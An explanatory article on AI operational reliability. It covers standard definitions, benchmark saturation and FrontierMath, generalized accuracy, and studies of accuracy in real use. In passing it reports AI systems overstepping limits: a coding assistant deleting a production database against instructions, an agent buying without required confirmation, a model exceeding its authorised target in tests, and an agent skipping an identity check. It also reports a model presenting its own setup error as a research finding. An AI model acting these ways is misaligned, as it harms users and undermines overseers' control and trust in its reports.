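# Operational reliability of AI systems: measuring dependable work, traceability, authority limits and intervention beyond benchmark accuracy

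## What operational reliability means and how it differs from accuracy

Operational reliability is how dependably an AI system does its assigned work in real use, including whether people can trace, limit and stop its actions. Most published figures about AI systems are benchmark scores, which measure something narrower. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with an agreed way of marking each answer right or wrong, and benchmark accuracy is the share of items a system gets right. For example, the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, has 165 tasks that call for web browsing, handling files and reasoning over several steps. A system that solves 132 of them scores 80%.

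People usually report such a score under the name of a model, meaning the trained network that turns an input into an output. A deployed system also contains instructions, documents it can look up, tools it can call, accounts and permissions, often a memory, and the people who use it or check it. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) gives an example of why this matters. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no single component has obviously failed and the model's benchmark score does not change.

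The gap between accuracy and operational reliability is wider for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by using tools and acting on outside systems. An agent asked to move a passenger to a later flight might search the airline's database, compare fares, change the booking and charge a card, all before anyone reads its final message.

### The standard definition, clause by clause

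*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition of reliability from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary by two international standards bodies. By this definition, an item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time interval and under given conditions. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, has nearly the same wording in its entry *reliability* (2015), with notes about operating cycles, distance run and maintenance that suggest it was written with machinery in mind.

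In IEC's *Mathematical expressions for reliability, availability, maintainability and maintenance support terms* (2016), an "item" can be anything from a single part to a whole system, so anyone making a reliability claim has to specify which item it covers. Benchmark scores usually cover a model inside a test harness, but an airline, for example, needs a claim about the deployed system.

Whether a system works *as required* can be judged only if someone has specified the requirement. A benchmark's answer key does this for the test, but a real job usually requires more than the key covers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that must verify the caller's identity, get the user's confirmation before changing a booking, and pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor. A test that checks only the final booking would not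 show whether the agent did any of these things.

The IEC's dictionary, Electropedia, defines *failure* (2015) as "loss of ability to perform as required", with severity ranging from insignificant to catastrophic. Accuracy does not measure severity. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents with the same accuracy, each completing 80% of its tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents and overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

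*For a given time interval.* An accuracy figure has no duration. The dictionary's probability version, Electropedia's *reliability, measure* (2015), does: R(t₁, t₂) is the probability of performing as required from t₁ to t₂. For a crude illustration, suppose a system handles each case correctly with probability p and the cases are independent. Then it gets through n cases without failure with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99 and n = 100 that is about 37%, so a system with 99% accuracy and a hundred cases a day has a clean day roughly one time in three. (Real failures tend to cluster, so the independence assumption is seldom quite right.)

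The interval can be measured in units other than clock time, such as miles driven, but the unit needs to be stated because leaving it out can reverse a comparison. Pan and colleagues reanalysed California's records of self-driving cars dropping out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per 1,000 miles (0.593 against Waymo's 0.083). For agents, the survey proposes using hours of task work or numbers of tool calls instead of miles.

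Reliability is defined under given conditions, and a benchmark's conditions may differ from those in which the system is used. Pan and colleagues ask for a written "operational envelope" covering the intended users, the kinds of input, the tools, and the expected drift and attacks. Suppose an airline's flight database starts returning its fields in a new order on Tuesday, with dates in a new format. Monday's test results no longer describe the system in use. The survey therefore requires documenting every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, which is demanding for software whose suppliers update it often.

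Rabanser and colleagues think a definition of reliability built for machinery does not transfer directly to agents. It requires a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of conditions, and in their view all three are ill-defined for agents at present. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, and it may meet web pages and instructions that nobody listed at design time. They propose measuring behaviour now and formalising the definition in parallel. Pan and colleagues would prefer engineers to write down what counts as failure, the operating envelope and the evidence for each deployment.

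The disagreement seems to depend mostly on the deployment. An agent that handles refunds for one airline has a written policy, a short list of tools and requests that can be counted, so its owner can fill in every clause. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for a general assistant with a browser and its user's passwords. There is also no agreed procedure to use instead, since the planned international specification, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026), was still a working draft in May 2026.

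### Reliability and its neighbours

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. If an agent handles the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and denying it twice, it is capable of approving the request, but a customer can't rely on the result.

If a system were always right, it would also always be consistent, and the distinction between accuracy and reliability would be pointless. Rabanser and colleagues grant this but reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks. The distinction does matter less as accuracy rises, because a system that is right 99% of the time has little room to be erratic. But at 10,000 cases a day, that system still fails a hundred times, and its owner will care whether the failures are always the same sort of case.

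Two agents can have the same accuracy but differ in reliability. Suppose both are 60% accurate, but one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, every time. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks to send to a person. The second agent's owner can't, because any task may fail on any run, and the chance of getting a particular task right five times in a row is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) likewise argues that targeted mitigation is possible when the set of failures is fixed but not when it shifts.

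NIST, again using ISO/IEC wording, calls a system robust if it keeps up its performance "under a variety of circumstances". Reliability is relative to stated conditions, whereas robustness concerns what happens when conditions vary. A booking agent is reliable within a web form's conditions, but not robust, if it works faultlessly with the form's date picker and books the wrong day when a customer types "Friday AM".

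Safety, in the same vocabulary, means not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. An agent that hands every single request to a human is about as safe as an agent can be, and it does none of its work. (Pan and colleagues count a justified handover as reliable behaviour, which seems right, but the word "justified" matters.)

Trustworthiness is the broadest of these terms. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and lists privacy, security, transparency and usability among its characteristics alongside reliability. A system can therefore be reliable without being trustworthy, for example if it screens loan applications exactly as its owner specified for years but exposes the applicants' data. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, so by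 its account an unreliable system should not count as trustworthy.

### What changes when the system acts

In 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to get. Rabanser and colleagues cite both cases. Neither failure was an inaccurate answer in the ordinary sense. Replit's assistant deleted the database successfully, but it was not allowed to do so. The urgent questions afterwards were exactly what it had done and whether anyone could undo it.

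Three properties address those concerns. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records what a system did, on what inputs, in which version and under whose authority. An authority limit restricts what a system is allowed to do, regardless of what it is able to do. Intervention is a human or automatic act that pauses, redirects, stops or reverses the system's work.

When an AI system only drafts or suggests, a person reads the output, decides whether it is acceptable and can discard it. Rabanser and colleagues call this person a reliability backstop, and say the arrangement has let coding assistants spread despite their imperfections. When an agent's output is the final action, no one fills this role, so another part of the system has to check the output and be able to stop it.

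Grouping these properties under "reliability" departs from the standard vocabulary. ISO/IEC has separate entries for accountability, which for systems means that one can trace actions uniquely to whoever or whatever performed them, and for controllability, which means that a human or other external agent can intervene. The Princeton paper also uses "reliability" narrowly. It divides reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics, and excludes availability and ease of repair as matters for the infrastructure that serves the model. The September 2026 survey keeps the four dimensions and adds two more.

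| Dimension | What it asks | Narrow sense (Princeton) | Wide sense (September 2026 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome? | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | Does performance hold when wording, formats or tools change or fail? | Yes | Yes |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence show when the system will succeed? | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | How often does the system break its constraints, and how badly? | Yes, scored apart | Yes |
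| Recoverability | Can people detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure? | No | Yes |
| Governability | Can people audit and constrain its decisions over time? | No | Yes |

Recoverability roughly matches intervention, and governability covers traceability and authority limits. Definitions of reliability differ in scope. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks, but MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, defines reliability as consistently following behavioural rules across varied circumstances, including when a malicious actor tries to make the system break them. If a hidden instruction on a web page caused an agent to leak customer records, MLCommons would count that against the agent's reliability.

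The narrow sense has the advantage of covering only how an agent behaves, which a laboratory can test. Whether a failure is recoverable also depends on backups, on-call staff and other things outside the agent. Operational reliability is a wide-sense term because the wide sense suits whoever is responsible for the whole deployed system, including its backups. The risk is that someone will average the parts into a single score. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% can still have a high average. Averaging in the properties that the wide sense adds creates the same problem, since an excellent log does not make up for a missing off switch.

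### Two hard cases

A system can be consistently wrong. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. If the chatbot had given every customer the same wrong answer, it would have scored very well on consistency alone. The Princeton measure of outcome consistency gives a perfect score to an agent that fails on every run, because the measure is meant to isolate randomness and leave correctness to accuracy.

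Under the ISO/IEC definition, by contrast, the chatbot is not reliable, because it does not perform "as required". The phrase "without failure" doesn't clearly exclude it, since failure is a loss of ability and this chatbot never had the ability. The probability version doesn't help either, because it usually assumes that the item works at the start. A rival definition, in Electropedia's *reliability, Internet of Things* (2020), also excludes the chatbot. It defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results", and nobody intended the chatbot's answer. The Indian standards body BIS points out that the international AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989:2022, uses this wording too.

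A chatbot that always gives the wrong answer is unreliable, but it may be less trouble than one that gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, because a single spot check would expose the error and a single correction might fix it. It therefore makes sense to establish that a system meets its requirements at all before counting how often it departs from them.

The second case is a system that is right but leaves no record. An airline agent that changes a booking correctly but keeps no log still meets the ISO/IEC definition if the requirements don't mention a log. But Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that makes a correct change after skipping the identity check, because the caller had volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no harm resulted, but another caller might have guessed the reference. Only a transcript would show that the agent had skipped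 the check.

This also happens in measured results. When the Princeton group read full transcripts from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Princeton University told NIST that final accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this. Pan and colleagues set a stricter standard. They count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure, and they consider a reliability claim valid only if documented evidence supports it. The first rule goes beyond the ISO/IEC definition unless the requirement says how the system must reach its answer. The second applies to claims about reliability, and it seems hard to reject. The unlogged agent may well be reliable in the narrow sense, but nobody has the evidence to say so. It falls short in the wide sense, which includes traceability.

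An AI agent can make the same booking in many ways, some of them forbidden, and the booking alone doesn't show which one it used. Judging the agent's reliability therefore requires a log of its actions. A mechanical thermostat keeps no log, but people reasonably call it reliable because it works in only one way and the room gets cold when it fails.

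## Why saturated benchmarks leave the question of dependable use open

Benchmark scores leave out most of what makes a system dependable, but for years they at least gave a rough idea of which system was better at the tested task. Many well-known benchmarks are now saturated, meaning that the best systems all score about the same, so the scores no longer show which of them is better.

### What saturation is and how common it is

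*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines saturation as the loss of "reliable discriminative power among top-performing models". For a benchmark to count as saturated, the top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and future models may still score differently on it. The definition does not depend on human performance, because models can all outperform people and still differ from one another.

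Their saturation index starts from the scores of the five best models, s₁ (the highest) to s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance with a different draw of questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

Five identical scores give S = 1, and S falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. An S of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is about 0.30 and S is about 0.92.

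Akhtar and colleagues applied this index to 60 text-only benchmarks and found that 29 had a value of at least 0.7. They also compared the results with 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, size and language.

The "nearly half" figure is less certain than it looks because it depends on how the index is calculated. A standard error normally shrinks as the number of questions, n, grows, but the formula uses √n in place of n to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. This makes the standard errors much larger. If all 500 questions were counted, MATH-500 would have an index of about 0.14, in the "low" band. In the paper's own check of this choice, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five bands. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't really separate saturation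 from stagnation. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how saturation was calculated. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

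Several supposed safeguards made no measurable difference, including free-form answers instead of multiple choice and questions that follow no template. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help either, though this result deserves little weight because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

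### FrontierMath Tier 4

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in 2024, when older mathematics tests could no longer distinguish between the leading models. In July 2025 it added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, condensing weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

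By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had also solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

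Evidence from an earlier model suggests that memorised answers do not explain high scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in an earlier version of the tier. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. Tier 4 therefore looks like what Akhtar and colleagues call desirable saturation, in which scores bunch together because the systems have mastered the task.

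Even so, the test has become too coarse to compare the leading models. The current version has 43 problems, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, scores normally come from the 41 private ones, so each problem is worth 2.4 points. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5's 90.2% to 37. Even with all 41 problems counted, the standard error of that gap is about five points, so a difference of three problems could easily be due to chance.

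The accuracy of the answer key also matters more as scores approach 100%. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven more. Before that, a system that made no mathematical mistakes could have scored well below 100%, and readers could not have told from the score whether the errors were the system's or the benchmark's.

### The argument from saturation

The argument that saturation calls for a different kind of evaluation runs roughly as follows:

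1. A saturated test cannot rank the systems at the top of it.
2. The few errors that remain may carry most of the harm.
3. A single score on a fixed test shows neither how errors are distributed nor how severe they are.
4. So anyone deciding whether to deploy a system has to measure something else.

The claim about ranking is true almost by definition, but it applies only to a single test, and pooling many benchmarks can still produce an order. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch's pooled index put Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra. The order also depends on which benchmarks are pooled. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra was five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol. In any case, a buyer who learns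 that two systems are tied still doesn't know whether both are fit for the job or neither is.

The errors that remain after accuracy improves may cause most of the harm. Suppose a refund agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Forty-nine of them cost $20 each, and one, a payment to a fraudster, costs $50,000. Fixing the 49 small mistakes raises accuracy from 95% to 99.9% but reduces losses by only about 2%. A developer trying to raise a benchmark score has no particular reason to start with the fraud, because every item is worth one point.

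The remaining errors of a spelling checker are probably about as trivial as the ones its developer has already fixed, and accuracy is nearly enough to judge such a system's dependability. But someone has to examine a system's failures to find out whether its remaining errors are this trivial.

The best-supported claim concerns what a single score leaves out. On FrontierMath, a system submits one answer per problem and gets one point or none. In 2025, Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, once through the ChatGPT web app and once through Epoch's own testing software. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same score for both runs, six problems or 13%. But the model solved eight different problems across the two runs and only four of them both times, so a third of the successes changed between runs without changing the score. The set-ups differed, which may explain part of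 this.

The news that AI has now solved every Tier 4 problem needs the same care, because it combines successes across different models and attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports an earlier count, in which 57% of FrontierMath problems had been solved at least once by at least one model. The owner of a deployed system has one model and usually needs it to succeed on the first attempt.

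The severity of a model's failures is just as hard to infer from a benchmark score. OpenAI separately tested whether models exceed their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% score on Tier 4 gave no way to predict that rate. The more accurate model behaved better here, but repeated testing is needed to establish whether more capable models are generally more reliable.

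The conclusion does follow, then, but it hardly depends on the point about ranking. The case for measuring reliability would stand even if no benchmark had ever saturated. At the time of GPT-5 Pro's two runs, the best models were failing most of Tier 4, and a single score was already a poor guide to which problems the model could be trusted with. Complaints about benchmarks are also much older than the current wave of saturation. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews around 100 publications on their limitations from 2014 to 2024.

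Saturation makes the question of dependable use more pressing, because a score of 97.6% is more likely than one of 13% to persuade someone to let a system work unsupervised. A high score also leaves fewer failures for studying how the model goes wrong. GPT-5 Pro's runs had about 40 failures each, whereas Astra's score corresponds to one.

### Harder benchmarks

When a benchmark saturates, the obvious response is to build a harder one, and benchmark builders are fairly confident that they can keep doing so. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, points to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 that lasted about two years. He argues that whenever someone wants an AI system to do a task it can't do, there is a benchmark to build.

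Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski describes one way to do it. In MirrorCode, an AI system has to rebuild an existing program using its documentation and a copy it can run, without seeing the source code. The largest programs so far have roughly 100,000 lines of code, and Adamczewski hopes the same set-up can work for programs with tens of millions. Even so, AI systems had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

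Epoch went further in September 2026 with 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. A system has $300 of computing and 72 hours for each problem, and it must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. The benchmark again leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it cannot rank the four models tied at zero, just as a saturated benchmark cannot rank models tied at 98%.

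Even if harder tests restore the ranking, they don't measure dependable use. Epoch also made further attempts on the same problems with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved one problem six times out of six and another four times out of four, but two others only once in three tries. The official score of 3% doesn't show these differences. Finding them was also expensive, as all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

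Whether a success rate is good enough depends on what happens to the failures, and making the benchmark problems harder doesn't change that. One success in three tries is very good for a mathematician, because the proof checker Lean rejects the bad proofs and a failed attempt only wastes some money. A refund agent with the same success rate is useless, because nothing comparable catches its failures.

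A better version of the objection asks for realistic benchmarks instead of merely harder ones. Burnham recommends choosing tasks that people care about in themselves, so that readers of the score don't have to extrapolate far. This helps, but it is difficult to do. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, supplies the documents a worker would need and asks for a finished document back, which Burnham considers much more self-contained than real work. Adamczewski admits to having once expected far larger effects on the economy from models that could answer half of GPQA. Adamczewski suspects that long, messy tasks are inherently hard to squeeze into a benchmark. (NIST likewise separates accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy beyond it.)

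Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) reports that the operator of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark recorded 62.7% for Astra with its standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider. Whether Astra has saturated the benchmark therefore depends on the set-up, and a company that deploys Astra will use a different set-up from either of these.

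A benchmark could still measure reliability. One that repeated every task, recorded the agent's actions and penalised the agent for exceeding its authority would cover a good part of dependable use. OpenAI's test of overstepping is a small step in that direction. The objection is right that better tests are the remedy, but they need to measure something other than the share of hard problems a system gets right.

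### What benchmarks can still do

Moritz Hardt is a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks. Hardt's essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* lists complaints about them, including gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, and concedes, "All of this is true." Hardt argues that benchmarks still drove decades of progress, and could do so because model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images the same size as the ImageNet dataset but designed to differ from it in every other way. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

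*Compass and certificate*, by Koyejo, who also co-authored the saturation study, distinguishes between using a benchmark to compare models and using it to certify one. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A benchmark can therefore be a good compass for a developer, who mainly needs to know whether a new version is better than the old one. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a certificate, which requires the score itself to be meaningful, not just the ranking.

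A saturated benchmark can no longer rank systems, which is what benchmarks were good at. Deployment decisions depend on a system's absolute level of performance, which benchmarks never measured reliably. A company can partly make up for this by running a pilot and watching the results. Koyejo points out that a regulator often can't, and may have to rely on evidence from before release or on ways of keeping the release reversible.

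Hardt doesn't think today's rankings are reliable either. Developers now train models on vast amounts of web text, so one model may have had more practice at the test than another. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Adding a weak model to a pooled ranking can also change the order of the leaders. Once models surpass the people evaluating them, using other models as judges saves limited work, because at the frontier even the best statistical correction for a judge's bias helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up Hardt's view as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

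Fixed benchmarks also make it possible to report failures alongside successes, which anyone measuring reliability should do. When an AI company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, outsiders seldom learn how many attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran every model on the same problems with the same budget, and Epoch published the failures along with the successes. Readers can therefore see a success rate of two solutions out of 68, which they could not work out from a press release that mentioned only the two solutions.

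## Why accuracy in a test-bed differs from accuracy in use

A success rate on a fixed set of problems describes only those problems. Someone deploying a system needs to know its deployed accuracy, which is the share of real cases it gets right with its actual users, data and tools. Deployed accuracy is often lower than benchmark accuracy, for several largely unrelated reasons. A test may omit kinds of cases that occur in practice, or include them in the wrong proportions. Users may describe their cases badly or misread the answers. The surrounding data and tools may change, suddenly or gradually. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

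A better model helps with only some of these problems, so it is worth finding out which ones are responsible before paying for an upgrade.

### From one set of questions to similar ones

The smallest change from a benchmark is to give the system other questions of the same sort. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all potential test items similar to them.

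The two need different margins of error. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model gets question i right, and let evaluators run each of n questions K times. Write W for the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how erratic the model is on a given question, and B for the variance of pᵢ from one question to another. The variance of the average score is then

- W / (nK) as an estimate of benchmark accuracy
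- B / n + W / (nK) as an estimate of generalized accuracy

The extra term, B / n, accounts for the fact that a different sample of questions might have been easier or harder. It shrinks only with more questions, not with more runs per question.

A model that averages 83% on a 100-question test may fall anywhere between two extremes. At one extreme, it always gets the same 83 questions right and the same 17 wrong. Every rerun gives exactly 83%, so there is no uncertainty about its accuracy on those questions (benchmark accuracy). But the standard error of its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions (generalized accuracy) stays at about 3.8 points however often the test is repeated. At the other extreme, the model has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. Running each question ten times then cuts the standard error of both kinds of accuracy from 3.8 points to 1.2.

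Real tests fall somewhere in between. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, describes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task consists of word problems about small tables, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. Across repeated runs, the models answered a given table question more consistently than a given logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. An evaluator would therefore learn relatively more by adding table questions and by rerunning logic questions.

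To estimate all this, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that is well established in other fields but uncommon among AI evaluators. In a simple version,

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + dᵢ

where pᵢⱼ is the chance that model j gets question i right, aⱼ is the model's ability and dᵢ is how easy the question is. The regression treats the dᵢ as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution. Averaging the success probability over that whole distribution, and not just over the questions in the test, gives generalized accuracy.

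Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. It gave much the same accuracy figures as simple averaging, with narrower margins of error, but required more assumptions about the data. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer who cares about anything beyond the exact test questions has no good reason to prefer the higher scorer. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to what the models found hard. Human experience may be just as poor a guide to which real cases will give a model trouble.

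Generalized accuracy is still accuracy on test questions. For GPQA, "similar" items are other carefully worded science questions with one agreed answer. A regression on exam answers cannot show how a system handles a customer who has lost the booking reference and is unsure which airport the flight leaves from.

### How a 95% system becomes a 77% system

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the remaining causes add up. A system that advises people on benefit claims gets 95% of familiar cases right and 70% of unfamiliar ones, such as claimants with income from two countries. Its benchmark contains only familiar cases, so its benchmark accuracy is 95%. In use, 30% of cases are unfamiliar:

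0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%

This assumes that users always supply the necessary facts. If they do so 85% of the time, and the system succeeds in only 20% of the remaining cases, deployed accuracy is

0.85 × 87.5% + 0.15 × 20% ≈ 77%

The error rate has more than quadrupled, from 5% to about 23%, and the model is exactly the same.

The breakdown also helps in choosing what to fix. Raising accuracy on unfamiliar cases from 70% to 80%, which might take a new model, would add about 2.6 points. Getting adequate information from 95% of users instead of 85%, perhaps with a better intake form, would add about 6.8 points.

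The calculation assumes that poor information is equally common in familiar and unfamiliar cases, which is doubtful, since people with complicated circumstances probably find them harder to describe. If all the poor information came from unfamiliar cases, overall accuracy would be slightly higher, at 80%, because the poor information would affect only cases where the system was already less accurate. But accuracy on the unfamiliar cases would drop to 45%, which the overall figure would not show.

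If a benchmark contains familiar and unfamiliar cases in the wrong proportions, its owner can reweight the results once the real proportions are known, but this is impossible if it has no unfamiliar cases at all. Test items can also be unrepresentative because the model saw them in training, which it can't have done with the real cases it meets in use. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets hidden from their developers. Hiding the datasets prevents training exposure from inflating the scores, but it doesn't make the test items more like real cases.

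### When people stand between the model and the result

The best evidence on users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised experiment at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. The experiment used ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

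Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

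In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. Accuracy therefore fell by roughly 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer.

Incomplete information from users explains part of the first loss. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only some of the necessary facts, and users mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also contributed, for instance by focusing on one unimportant term in a message. As for the second loss, the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was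 told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The gap for conditions may be overstated. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. For the response, where everyone picked exactly one option, the gap was about 12 points. The participants also weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will also do better. A model that asks good questions could recover much of the missing information, but the user might still believe the wrong part of its answer.

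Bean and colleagues also tested whether they could have predicted the result without recruiting 1,298 people. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, the models scored above 80% while the human participants scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results for each scenario had no relationship to those of real people. Their results also varied much too little. For the choice of response, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario were either all right or all wrong across ten trials.

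### When the model does the whole job

The gap remains even without a user in the process, because real work also differs from test questions. Epoch AI gave AI models its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October, with six models and 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

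Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still call this a failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment and set too low a text limit for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

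Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of pooled benchmarks. Anyone choosing between them by that index would have missed a 17-point difference in how well they did this employer's work.

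These percentages measure how much of the standard a piece of work met. Accuracy in the sense of the share of tasks done acceptably was zero for every model. A user who is happy to fix a draft will care more about the 82%, while one who wants to hand the task over completely will care more about the zero.

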